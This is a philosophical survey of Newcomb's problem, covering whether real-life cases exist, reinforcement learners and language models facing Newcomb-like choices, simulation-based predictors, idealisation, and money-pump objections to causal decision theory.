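Even when the prediction is made first and nobody will ever find out what the person did, the person can usually see the result of the prediction before acting. A customer left alone with the till, or a tenant who has been given the keys, already knows that they were trusted. Such cases resemble Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, or Parfit's hitchhiker, so EDT and CDT recommend the same act in them.

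A Newcomb-like case with a real predictor needs a response that is already fixed but still unknown to the person choosing. Suppose an employee can spend the last hour of her final day tidying up files that nobody will check, or go home early. If her manager expected her to stay, he has already posted a confidential letter recommending her for a $1,000 bonus. If a free hour is worth $50 to her, EDT recommends staying as long as the probability of the bonus is more than five percentage points higher given that she stays than given that she leaves. Many managers may judge character well enough to meet that threshold.

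But the employee also knows a lot about herself. She knows how conscientious she has been at work, which is probably what the manager went by, and she can feel how much she wants to go home. For the case to be Newcomb-like, she must learn something about the letter from her choice that she couldn't have worked out from these facts, and she must have no wish to be helpful for its own sake. Such a case could well happen, but it would be hard for anyone to be sure she was in one. So Bermúdez's scepticism about the usual examples seems much closer to the truth than the claim that most decisions are Newcomb-like, although rejecting the examples so far doesn't prove that there are no real cases.

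Other popular candidates are the Prisoner's Dilemma between similar people and voting in a large election, where your decision may be evidence of what thousands of like-minded people will do. Neal thinks both are closer to the impersonal problem than to the original, because nobody has made a prediction about you in particular.

### Machines with a known policy

An observer can know much more about how a machine decides than about how a person does. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its way of deciding is called its *policy*, which gives the probability of each act in each situation. In the usual mathematical models, the outcome depends on the situation and on what the program does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) introduced the *Newcomblike decision process*, in which the outcome can also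 depend directly on the policy.

The main example is a self-driving car. Suppose engineers let the car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which day it is, so they treat the car the same on both. The car has fewer accidents on careful days and loses only a little time, so careful driving looks better. But if the company puts thousands of careful cars on the road, other drivers will learn that these cars always give way and will start cutting them off. The cars will become much slower, and some of the gain in safety will disappear.

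Newcomb's problem has a simple version of this kind. Let p be the probability with which the program's policy takes one box. The visible box holds 5, and the Predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p. The average rewards are:

One-boxing: 10p

Two-boxing: 10p + 5

Following the policy as a whole: 10p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But many learning programs keep an estimate of what each act earns and gradually shift towards the act with the higher estimate. Whatever p is, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, so such a program drifts towards two-boxing and ends up earning 5. Bell and colleagues prove that if a program of this type settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every act it chooses is the best one available given that the program follows that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem,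 the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes.

This result depends on what the Predictor responds to, so it may support CDT less than it appears to. Here the Predictor responds to p. When a program that nearly always one-boxes tries two-boxing as an experiment, the Predictor doesn't foresee the experiment, so the box is almost certainly full and the program collects 15. Bell and colleagues point out that in most versions the Predictor forecasts the act itself, with a fixed accuracy, and that an ordinary model can then represent the problem. If that accuracy were 0.9, one-boxing would earn 9 on average and two-boxing 6, so the same program would learn to take one box. If we are told only that the Predictor is good at predicting the program, we can't tell whether the program will learn to take one box or both.

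In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time, which is also the best policy. But a program that almost always picks whichever act currently looks better can never settle on that policy, and keeps switching its choice of city, as the servant does.

The objection about reputation applies to the self-driving car too. Other drivers bully the cars because they have met similar ones or read about them. For the company this is an ordinary causal problem, since installing careful software causes drivers to take advantage, and a company that follows CDT will take that into account. Something like Newcomb's problem arises only for a single car choosing a single manoeuvre among drivers who respond to its known policy. Bell and colleagues say that most real situations are only partly Newcomblike, because most of a car's surroundings respond to what it does rather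 than to its policy. They also accept that game theory can describe some of these cases, with the company moving first and the drivers responding, but they prefer their own model, partly because it doesn't assume that the drivers respond rationally.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that played Newcomb's problem against a fallible Predictor. The program was an infra-Bayesian agent, which can consider several sets of probabilities without deciding how likely each one is, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. The visible box held $1 and the opaque one $10 or nothing. The Predictor read the program's policy, which took only the opaque box with probability p, and predicted its choice with accuracy R. The chance of a full opaque box was therefore p × (2R − 1) +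 (1 − R). When R is above 0.5, raising p increases this chance but gives up the visible dollar more often, so it raises the average winnings only if 10 × (2R − 1) is more than 1, or R > 0.55. The program one-boxed above this accuracy and two-boxed below it.

EDT has the same threshold when one prize is ten times the other. The result is also less impressive than it sounds, because the programmers gave the agent the payoffs and the Predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The agent seems to have succeeded because it compared whole policies, whereas the programs that Bell and colleagues studied compare acts.

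### Language models and their copies

A language model can run in many places at once, so one copy's decision may be very good evidence of another's. It can therefore face something like Newcomb's problem without anyone having to predict its choice. Researchers can also ask the model about such cases as often as they like.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes a test of this kind called DTBench. It has 407 questions with objectively correct answers about how to reason in Newcomb-like situations, and 130 about the tested model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. Random guessing would get 40 per cent of those 407 right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was getting 98 per cent by August 2026. One expert wrote most of the questions and another independently checked every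 answer. They could hardly have agreed on so many answers if descriptions of Newcomb-like cases never determined a correct one.

The attitude questions are harder to interpret. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding, from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to be more favourable to EDT. But a question may also measure something else. In one example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong post, a programmer asks an assistant whether her code will behave as she wants. The assistant notices that the code will produce an AI that behaves more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether it must warn her. The model answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, although someone could easily answer "no" without preferring CDT.

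Another LessWrong post, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, reports an informal check of seven leading models in early 2026. All seven took one box. When the author reduced the large prize from $1 million to $1,001, two of the models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to two-boxing. DeepSeek and Grok both assumed a Predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time and calculated that one-boxing was worth about $990 and two-boxing about $1,010, but Grok still took one box. The author suggests that Grok's answer was more principled. But EDT and FDT also recommend two-boxing at that accuracy, so it is hard to see which principle Grok followed. They recommend one-boxing only if the accuracy is above 99.95 per cent, and the prompt didn't specify an accuracy. The author asked only a few times, and warns that wording and account settings may have affected the answers.

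Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma after telling each one how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six always defected at 0, switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent, in 7 games out of 10, but never at 100. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

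The models' written reasoning suggests why they differed. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice and used it to calculate an expected value, much as EDT recommends. Models that defected throughout tended to argue that they had no control over the other player, as a causal theorist would.

This is a real choice in which a player's act may be evidence of something it doesn't cause. But as Bermúdez insisted, a chooser also needs a good reason to accept the correlation, and the models did not require a strong one. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, and some models cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable.

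Training can also change which decision theory a model prefers. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the other player lost 1. The model attempted each problem 16 times. The researchers scored each attempt by the average points it would earn against the other attempts, and reinforced those that did better than the group average.

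Suppose a share c of the other attempts cooperate. An attempt then earns 2c − 1 on average if it cooperates and 2c if it defects. Defecting always earns 1 point more, so the training rewards it, even though each attempt would earn 1 point if all cooperated and nothing if all defected. Bell and colleagues described this problem, which arises because the training compares acts while holding the other attempts' behaviour fixed.

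The effect spread beyond the game. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory in open discussion. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 of its answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The researchers had designed the training to make such an effect easy to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in the training companies actually use. But if 70 steps of training on a game can shift a model's opinion this far, most models' preference for one-boxing is weak evidence that one-boxing is right.

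## Whether near-perfect prediction requires simulating the chooser

A Predictor who sorts people into categories might be right three times in four. Nozick wanted one that is almost certain to be right, and it is hard to see how statistics about groups could achieve that. The obvious alternative is to copy the chooser's mind onto a computer and see what the copy does. But the copy would also see two boxes and wonder what to take, so a chooser who knows about this method can't be sure that she isn't the copy. If she is, the Predictor has not yet filled the real box, and her decision will determine its contents. The two-boxer's argument relies on the contents already being fixed, so if near-perfect prediction needs a running copy, explaining how the Predictor works may change the problem.

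### Why one choice might be as hard to predict as everything else

Anything in a person's head can affect which boxes she takes. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson imagines a chooser whose irritation with the Predictor reminds him of Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who told him off for hiding candy bars. "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar" have 27 letters in total. Since 27 is odd, and taking only one box would be an odd thing to do, he takes one box. A Predictor who didn't know about Andrew could only have guessed this choice. Aaronson therefore calls the prediction "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can reliably make it can predict everything else about you. The term comes from computer science, where a method for solving a "complete" problem would also solve every other problem in its class.

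Aaronson (2013) argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that no test could distinguish a perfect predictor of your actions from a second copy of you. Both would respond to every situation exactly as you would, so in his view we would have no grounds for calling one of them you and the other a mere model.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, independently reached a similar conclusion, first written up twenty years earlier in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected. People often predict one another's choices, but any part of a person's memory can influence a difficult choice. Neal saw no plausible way to predict such choices accurately except by measuring the brain in detail and simulating it, and thought anyone who believed there was another way should at least hint at it. In the 2026 paper, Neal uses an accuracy of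 0.9999 as an example. The Predictor would have to simulate the room as well as the brain, because a choice might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation.

A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that the Predictor needs to forecast only one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that a chooser could base the choice on any memory. That is true, but it shows only that some possible choosers are hard to predict. The Predictor's accuracy depends on the people who actually play, and few of them will choose that way.

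Suppose a method that takes less computation than simulation is always right about people with settled views, and right half the time about people whose choice depends on a passing thought. Its accuracy could reach 0.9999 only if at most one player in 5,000 were in the second group. The proportion among the general public is surely higher, so Neal's argument is persuasive at this accuracy. The argument is weaker at an accuracy of 0.99, which would allow one player in 50.

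The Predictor could also invite only people with settled views, such as philosophers who have defended an answer in print, and look up what they wrote. It would then seldom be wrong. But players who knew about this method could work out what was in the opaque box, and then even by EDT they should take both boxes.

The same commenter pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the Predictor could forecast one-boxing just by checking whether a player accepted the solution. It would not need to make a copy of the player, so the player would no longer have Aaronson's reason to one-box.

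### What CDT recommends to someone who may be the copy

Let s be the probability the chooser assigns to being the copy, and suppose she wants the real player to win as much as possible, whether she is the copy or the real player. The table, adapted from Neal, shows what the real player receives.

| | She is real, box full | She is real, box empty | She is the copy, real player takes one | She is the copy, real player takes both |
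|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Neither choice dominates any more. One-boxing costs the real player $1,000 if she is real and gains the real player $1,000,000 if she is the copy, so CDT recommends it if:

s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

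This simplifies to s > 1/1,001. If the Predictor runs one copy and she thinks she is equally likely to be either person, s is 0.5 and one-boxing is ahead by $499,500 under CDT. Neal gets the same figure, which doesn't depend on the Predictor's accuracy. Under EDT, one-boxing is ahead by $999,000 × R. At high accuracy this is about twice CDT's figure, because EDT also treats her one-boxing as evidence that the other person will one-box.

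A LessWrong post, *Simulation aware causal decision theory*, also arrives at $499,500. Some commenters objected that a theory in which a choice affects an earlier forecast isn't CDT. But neither the copy nor the real player affects the past, because the copy chooses before the forecast and the real player chooses after it. The chooser doesn't know which one she is. One reply compared her to someone who knows she is descended from a famous person but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild, which is a kind of uncertainty CDT can handle.

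Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends one-boxing for a different reason than the simulation argument does. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent doesn't have to suspect that she is the Predictor's simulation, because she treats her decision as determining both the prediction and her own act. In the simulation argument, her decision affects only one of these, depending on whether she is the simulation or the real chooser.

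The post applies the same reasoning to the counterfactual mugging, where Omega asks the player for $100 if a coin lands tails and rewards her if it lands heads and Omega predicted she would pay. Suppose Omega runs a copy of her only if the coin lands heads. Exactly one person then hears the request whichever way the coin lands, and she is equally likely to be the copy or the real player. By CDT's standard, paying is worth $4,950, the same as being a payer was worth before the toss.

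The value of s is harder to determine if the Predictor simulates only some of the players. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a Predictor with an accuracy of 0.75 that tosses a coin for each player. On tails it runs a copy of the player and fills the box according to the copy's choice, and on heads it decides at random whether to fill the box. Philosophers disagree about cases like this. "Halfers" hold that the chooser would face the boxes however the coin landed, so she still has a 50 per cent chance of being in a world with a copy, and a 25 per cent chance of being the copy. "Thirders" count the people who might be in her position, one on heads and two on tails, and give her a one in three chance of being each of them.

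Both figures are far above 1/1,001, so the disagreement makes no difference here. It matters only if the Predictor rarely runs a copy. If the Predictor runs one with probability m and otherwise fills the box at random, its accuracy is (1 + m)/2. Halfers set s at m/2 and thirders set it at m/(1 + m). CDT then recommends one-boxing to halfers if the accuracy is above about 0.501, and to thirders if it is above 0.5005, which is exactly EDT's threshold. Cooper and colleagues cite a theorem by Piccione and Rubinstein that explains this match. It implies that CDT combined with thirding always permits the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, as long as the world depends on the agent's policy only through exact copies of her.

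### Several unreliable copies

A Predictor whose copies are imperfect might run several and follow the majority. Neal considers one that runs three, and assumes that the player and all her copies take one box with the same probability p, using some random method. She then has a 3/4 chance of being a copy. A copy's choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from taking one box is therefore:

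3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

If she is sure that the others will all take one box, her choice as a copy can't change the majority, and two-boxing is better by $250 on average. So she should not be certain to one-box. The gain from two-boxing is zero when her probability of one-boxing is p = 0.999833, so she takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times. This earns the real player an extra $1,000 on those occasions, or about 17 cents on average, and costs her about 8 cents on average because two copies occasionally take both boxes. Her average winnings are $1,000,000.08. The gain over always one-boxing is trivial, but Neal uses the case to show that we shouldn't treat the player and her copies as a single person who must always choose alike.

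If a convinced two-boxer is sure that her copies will take both boxes, p is 0 in the same formula. Her choice then can't change the majority, so CDT recommends taking both boxes, and the real player leaves with $1,000. EDT recommends taking one box if her choice is good evidence of what her copies will do. The theories can therefore still disagree when the Predictor uses several copies. Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem implies that CDT permits the best policy, but CDT may also permit worse ones. CDT and EDT are guaranteed to agree only when one copy's choice determines the forecast.

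### Whether the copy is conscious, and what it wants

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system processes information rather than what it is made of. If functionalism is false, a simulated copy of the player might be a "zombie", which behaves like her but has no experiences. A player who knows she has experiences would then know she is real. Neal thinks that in that case she should treat the forecast like one based on categories, so under causal decision theory (CDT) she should take both boxes.

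However, she would have to be very confident that the copy is not conscious. Suppose the Predictor is certain to run one copy, and she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is conscious. Her chance of being the copy is then 5 per cent if she is a halfer and about 9 per cent if she is a thirder, so CDT still recommends one-boxing. To bring s below 1/1,001, she would have to be at least 99.8 per cent sure that the copy is not conscious.

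The assumption that the copy cares what the real player wins is easier to reject. *Simulation aware causal decision theory* acknowledges that the argument could fail here. The Predictor will presumably switch the copy off soon after it answers, so if the copy doesn't care what the real player wins, it has no reason to prefer either choice. The player should then decide as if she were real, and EDT and CDT disagree as before.

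Aaronson simply assumes that the copy wants the real player to win. In 2006, Neal suggested that the copy might feel sympathy for the real player, or that the player might have been planning to give the money to charity anyway. The later paper argues that indifference would be bizarre in someone who has nearly the same thoughts as the real player and can't be sure that she isn't the real player. Neal thinks such indifference may not be coherent, because selfish people already care about a future self who will differ from them somewhat.

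This last argument is not convincing. A selfish person can consistently care about her future self but not about the real player, because her future self will remember today, while the real player will never remember being the copy. But if s is 0.5, CDT recommends one-boxing as long as she would, as the copy, value a dollar for the real player at more than a tenth of a cent for herself. Most people would probably care at least that much. A philosopher can still restore the conflict by stipulating that the player cares only about money that she herself will live to spend.

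### Accurate forecasts without a copy

One can often work out what a program will do without running it. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a forum post, describes an agent that, like Nesov's, searches for proofs about what it would win, and proves in a few lines that the agent takes one box. The agent consults an oracle for the halting problem, which no ordinary computer can contain, so the post perfectly predicts the choice of an agent that the forecaster could not have simulated. If the Predictor works this way, the player cannot be a simulated copy, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

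This refutes the general claim that perfect prediction requires simulation, but it is less clear whether the result applies to people. The proof is short because the agent follows a simple procedure by design. Aaronson's chooser, who counts the letters in his memories, follows no such procedure. Proving what he will do might require going through his thoughts one by one, which begins to look like simulating him. People who decide on a firm principle are more like the agent, but they may then be able to work out the forecast themselves.

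Cooper and colleagues suggest that the chooser should perhaps identify with the forecast even if the Predictor doesn't simulate her. If something is certain to match her act, she could treat it as an exact copy of herself. This would extend the argument to Predictors who use proofs, but it abandons what made the argument attractive to causal theorists. A player can reasonably wonder whether she is a simulated person with thoughts like hers, but it is hard to see how she could wonder whether she is the last line of a proof. Cooper and colleagues also show that if the world responds discontinuously to the agent's policy, then in some cases no reasonable view about where she might be will always let CDT permit the best policy. Nozick's Being responds discontinuously, since it leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises even slightly.

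A good enough copy of a person may also be impossible. Quantum mechanics rules out duplicating an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. Neal thinks a simulation could probably produce a conscious being quite like the player, but that some players' copies would often choose differently from the players themselves. Aaronson considers it an open scientific question whether anyone can copy a mind accurately enough. Anyone with access to a program on an ordinary digital computer can copy it exactly, so neither problem arises there. But Neal is unsure whether running the same program on two computers would create two conscious beings or one, and if it creates only one, it isn't clear what s would mean.

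### What happens to the high-accuracy case

One of Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem is that the player knows the set-up. A player who might be a copy doesn't know that the boxes have already been filled. Telling her that she is real would not help, because an accurate copy must be told the same thing. Neal concludes that if this breaks the condition, Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect Predictor is impossible. If it doesn't, the problem is possible, but CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box when the Predictor runs a single copy. In either case, the strong intuition in favor of taking one box from a near-perfect Predictor is no evidence for EDT over CDT.

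The original conflict stands if proofs or a coarser model could be just as accurate, the story specifies that the Predictor uses such a method, and the player believes it. But most versions leave open how the Predictor works, so CDT's advice depends on what the player suspects. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the Predictor uses a copy of her and a 20 per cent chance that such a copy would be conscious. The chance that she is a conscious copy is then about 2 to 4 per cent, at least twenty times the threshold. So critics don't have to show that simulation is the only way to predict so well, as long as the player can't rule out that the Predictor uses it.

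As with suspicions of cheating, reducing the large prize to $10,000 would restore the conflict for this player, because the threshold for s would rise to 1 in 11. A Predictor with an accuracy of 0.9 who is known to use categories avoids the difficulty altogether. Lower accuracy alone is not enough, because a Predictor with a poor record can still simulate people very well. In Neal's example, the Predictor simulates people almost perfectly but has a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly.

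## Whether a case must be possible to count as a test

Nobody may ever be able to build a near-perfect Predictor, and even one that works from categories will probably never offer anyone a million dollars. Many defenders of Newcomb's problem think this doesn't matter. Physics students learn from exercises with frictionless pulleys and perfect vacuums, and these defenders see the Predictor as the same kind of simplification.

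### The Predictor as an idealisation

The LessWrong post *Is Omega Impossible?* argues that problems presuming Omega are nearly useless because Omega is nearly impossible. It compares the usual story to an exercise that tells students to assume 2 + 2 = 5, from which they can prove anything. One commenter answers that these problems are idealised tests that expose the strengths and weaknesses of formal theories, and that nobody poses them to prepare for meeting Omega. Another adds that a procedure for a very powerful AI should not break down in unusual cases, even if everyone who claims to be Omega is a con man. thiagovscoelho rejects a comparison with physics and calls such models "actively reality-denying" rather than merely idealised.

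A third commenter defends Newcomb's problem by comparing the infallible Omega to a frictionless pulley, which is a useful idealisation because real pulleys behave more and more like it as their friction decreases. Omega is likewise the limit of ever more accurate predictors. If the Predictor's accuracy is R, the advantage of one-boxing for EDT is (2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which rises smoothly to $999,000 as R approaches 1. For CDT, two-boxing is $1,000 better at every accuracy. Neither figure jumps at the limit, provided that the Predictor's method stays the same. But if R can approach 1 only when the Predictor simulates the chooser, the analogy with the pulley fails, because a simulation may add a second person to the case, and CDT may then recommend one-boxing.

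Physicists can check a calculation about frictionless pulleys against real ones, so they don't need to consult their intuitions about the idealised case. Philosophers often use their intuitions about what is sensible in an imaginary case as evidence. Idealisation makes it easier to work out what each theory recommends, but it doesn't make those intuitions more reliable.

### The problem as a short program

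The idealisation is most complete when someone writes the problem as a program, as cousin_it (Vladimir Slepnev) did in the 2010 post *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. In slightly different notation, the program is:

```
def world():
    visible = 1000
    opaque = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return opaque + (visible if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The function agent() is the player's decision procedure and returns 1 for one box or 2 for both. As in Nesov's version, the program calls it once for the forecast and once for the choice, so the two always match.

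Writing the problem as a program rules out trickery and removes any doubt about the Predictor's record. It also answers the suspicion that the story is like assuming 2 + 2 = 5. The program returns a definite payoff for any agent that eventually returns 1 or 2, so at least this version of the problem is consistent. This does not refute Mackie, who wanted an open choice with no causal influence on the box's contents, because the code does not represent freedom or causation.

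The program also doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. As Vladimir_Nesov points out in *Controlling Constant Programs*, world() takes no input, so its code completely determines its output. If the agent returns 1, the output is 1,000,000. To evaluate two-boxing, someone has to imagine editing the program, and there are two obvious ways to do this:

| Imagined change | Output |
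|---|---|
| None (the agent returns 1) | 1,000,000 |
| Both calls return 2 | 1,000 |
| Only the second call returns 2 | 1,001,000 |

An FDT agent, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe her, changes both calls, while a CDT agent who is sure the boxes are already full or empty changes only the second. The program gives no reason to prefer one approach over the other.

It also leaves out causal information that CDT needs. A programmer could call agent() once, store the answer, and use it both to fill the box and to pay the player. Every agent would win the same amount as before. But this version could equally describe someone who cheats by filling the box after the choice, in which case CDT would recommend one-boxing.

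The program does show that an impossible option need not make a whole problem impossible. If the agent's code makes it return 1, it is logically impossible for it to return 2, yet the agent still has to consider doing so. The agent in cousin_it's post, like Nesov's, takes the option with the highest proved winnings. It can never prove that the option it will reject is contradictory. If it could, it could also prove that this option earns any sum whatever, since anything follows from a contradiction. It would then take that option, which would no longer be contradictory. (Nesov's agent showed that useless conditionals can still lead such a procedure astray.)

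### Cases nobody will meet

Other critics accept that the problem is consistent but refuse to rely on intuitions about what David Lewis called "goofball cases". They reasonably worry that people who learned what sensible choices look like in a world without Predictors may bring assumptions from that world into the story, such as a suspicion that the choice affects the box. Neal also wants theories to agree with carefully considered intuitions about realistic problems, which is one reason to describe cases that someone could build.

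Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, replied that people face the same problem in ordinary life. Suppose that two prisoners can each take $1,000, and that each receives $1 million if the other leaves the $1,000. Neither can affect whether she gets the million. This becomes Newcomb's problem if the million depends on a forecast of her own choice instead of the other prisoner's choice. One way to forecast her choice is to put a replica of her in the same situation and see what it does. The other prisoner is already in that situation, and may be a rough replica of her. Lewis argued that the forecast doesn't have to be very reliable, or come before the choice, so long as the choice doesn't affect it.

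That shows the two problems have the same structure, but not that the theories often conflict in real life. Lewis noted that the theories agree if the prisoners are too different or likely to choose at random. According to Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Bermúdez accepts that people face choices with this structure but thinks, much as Eells did, that a real chooser usually learns nothing new about the forecast from her act.

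Gallow's example is a Calvinist who believes that God decided long ago who will go to heaven. For her, resisting temptation is evidence that she is saved, although it cannot make her saved. She faces this decision even if the theology is false, because she believes it. EDT and CDT both evaluate acts by the chooser's beliefs, so a test requires a possible chooser with suitable beliefs, but those beliefs need not be true. The same applies to cases with Predictors. Shafir and Tversky's participants could face something close to Newcomb's problem even though the program they had read about did not exist.

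### A loss that someone would want to cause

Someone who thinks one-boxing is rational might still have no practical reason to give up CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) observe in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that two-boxing has a negligible expected cost if people are very unlikely to face Newcomb's problem. For example, if a person has a one-in-a-billion chance of ever facing the problem, and two-boxing would cost her $999,000, her expected loss is about a tenth of a cent.

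Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore construct a case in which another person profits from the follower of CDT, and so has a motive to set it up. They call it Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both of them think her prediction is right with probability 0.75. If he buys a box, it contains money only if she was wrong, so her average profit is:

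$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

CDT still tells him to buy. She cannot have predicted that he would buy both boxes, so at least one of them contains money. Before he decides, his probabilities that each box contains money must therefore add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 0.5. By CDT's standard, buying that box is worth at least:

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

Once he has paid, even he thinks the box is probably empty. EDT would have told him to keep his dollar.

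They also describe a version in which the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so CDT tells him to pay the 20 cents. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

The seller does not need to predict very well. If she is right 55 per cent of the time about which box he buys, and puts $2.10 in the other one, she makes 5.5 cents on average, while he expects to gain at least 5 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock, paper, scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more often than it lost, against opponents who had every reason to be unpredictable.

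A buyer could protect himself by tossing a coin, if the seller cannot foresee the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that CDT always rates at least one of the boxes at least as highly as the coin, so some of its followers will not toss one. A seller who sees the buyer toss a coin could also empty both boxes before the buyer chooses a box, and CDT would then recommend against tossing it.

A defender of CDT might say that the theory is not meant for situations like this and should not be judged by them. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect few decision theorists to accept this defense, since causal theorists themselves use Newcomb's problem to show what is distinctive about CDT. People will also want a decision theory for computer programs, and a seller who has a program's code may be able to predict its choices perfectly.

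Even if the argument succeeds, it does not require anyone to one-box. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer could consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the least favourable set. For each box, at least one set makes it probably empty, so he would buy neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so pays $1,000 more on every set. The case is therefore a stronger objection to CDT's usual formula than to two-boxing.

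### Logical, physical and practical impossibility

A logically impossible case can't serve as a test, because every recommendation follows from a story that contradicts itself. Lewis discussed an example in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). Causal theorists say that Newcomb's Predictor rewards irrationality, so one might look for a similar predictor who rewards in advance whatever is irrational according to EDT. But the chooser has to know about the reward, and once she does, making that choice is good news about her winnings, so EDT recommends it. The story requires EDT to reject a choice that it would recommend, so Lewis called it self-contradictory, "unlike the Newcomb problem".

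Physical impossibility is a less serious problem. Neal suggested in 2006 that the laws of quantum mechanics might prevent anyone from simulating a brain accurately enough for near-perfect prediction. But quantum mechanics isn't part of EDT or CDT, and someone who knew little physics could reasonably believe that she faced such a Predictor. The impossibility matters only if the verdict depends on the feature that the laws of nature rule out. EDT and CDT conflict even if the Predictor is less than nearly perfect. But someone who one-boxes only when the Predictor is nearly perfect does rely on that accuracy, and needs to explain how the Predictor achieves it.

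A case is impossible in practice if, for example, no organisation would pay hundreds of millions of dollars to run it. This doesn't change which recommendation is correct, just as whether a bridge would collapse under a load doesn't depend on whether anyone will ever put that load on it. It does affect how much harm a mistaken theory would do. A person who wants a useful rule for everyday decisions can ignore such cases, but a philosopher who claims that CDT describes rational choice in general cannot.

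### Newcomb insurance

Arif Ahmed's *Newcomb insurance* problem is harder to classify. In the first stage, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the Predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the player must bet on whether the forecast was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are:

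| | Forecast one-boxing | Forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose R is 0.8. At the second stage, betting "right" is worth 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75, or $5, so both theories recommend it. A follower of CDT who foresees this will take one box if she thinks the Predictor probably forecast one-boxing, and both boxes if she thinks it probably forecast two-boxing. Either way, she would have won $50 more, whatever the forecast was, by making the other choice of boxes and then betting "wrong".

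Ahmed uses this against a familiar argument for two-boxing, that a one-boxer knows she could have done better by taking the other box as well. He argues that anyone who applies the principle behind this argument to single choices should also apply it to sequences, where CDT violates it. EDT violates it too, since its followers take one box and bet "right". Ahmed aims to show that the principle gives no reason to prefer CDT.

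Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, replies that a person directly controls only the choice in front of her. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* makes a similar reply, comparing her later self to another player. Two people who defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would both have done better by cooperating, but a causal theorist can still hold that each chose rightly. Schwarz admits that the two-stage case remains puzzling, because the person learns nothing between the stages and her goals stay the same. If she made both decisions at once, CDT would no longer let her settle on betting "right". He accepts this difference because she would control both decisions only if she made them together.

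Neal instead argues that nobody could create this situation without simulating the player's thoughts. He considers a follower of CDT who compares whole plans and therefore rejects both plans that involve betting "right". Taking one box and betting "wrong" guarantees $75. Taking both and betting "wrong" is worth $200 × p − $25, where p is her probability that the Predictor forecast one-boxing, so it is better if p is above 0.5. As she becomes convinced that she will take both, p falls to 0.2 and that plan is worth only $15. If she switches to taking one box, p rises to 0.8 and taking both looks worth $135, so she can never settle on either plan.

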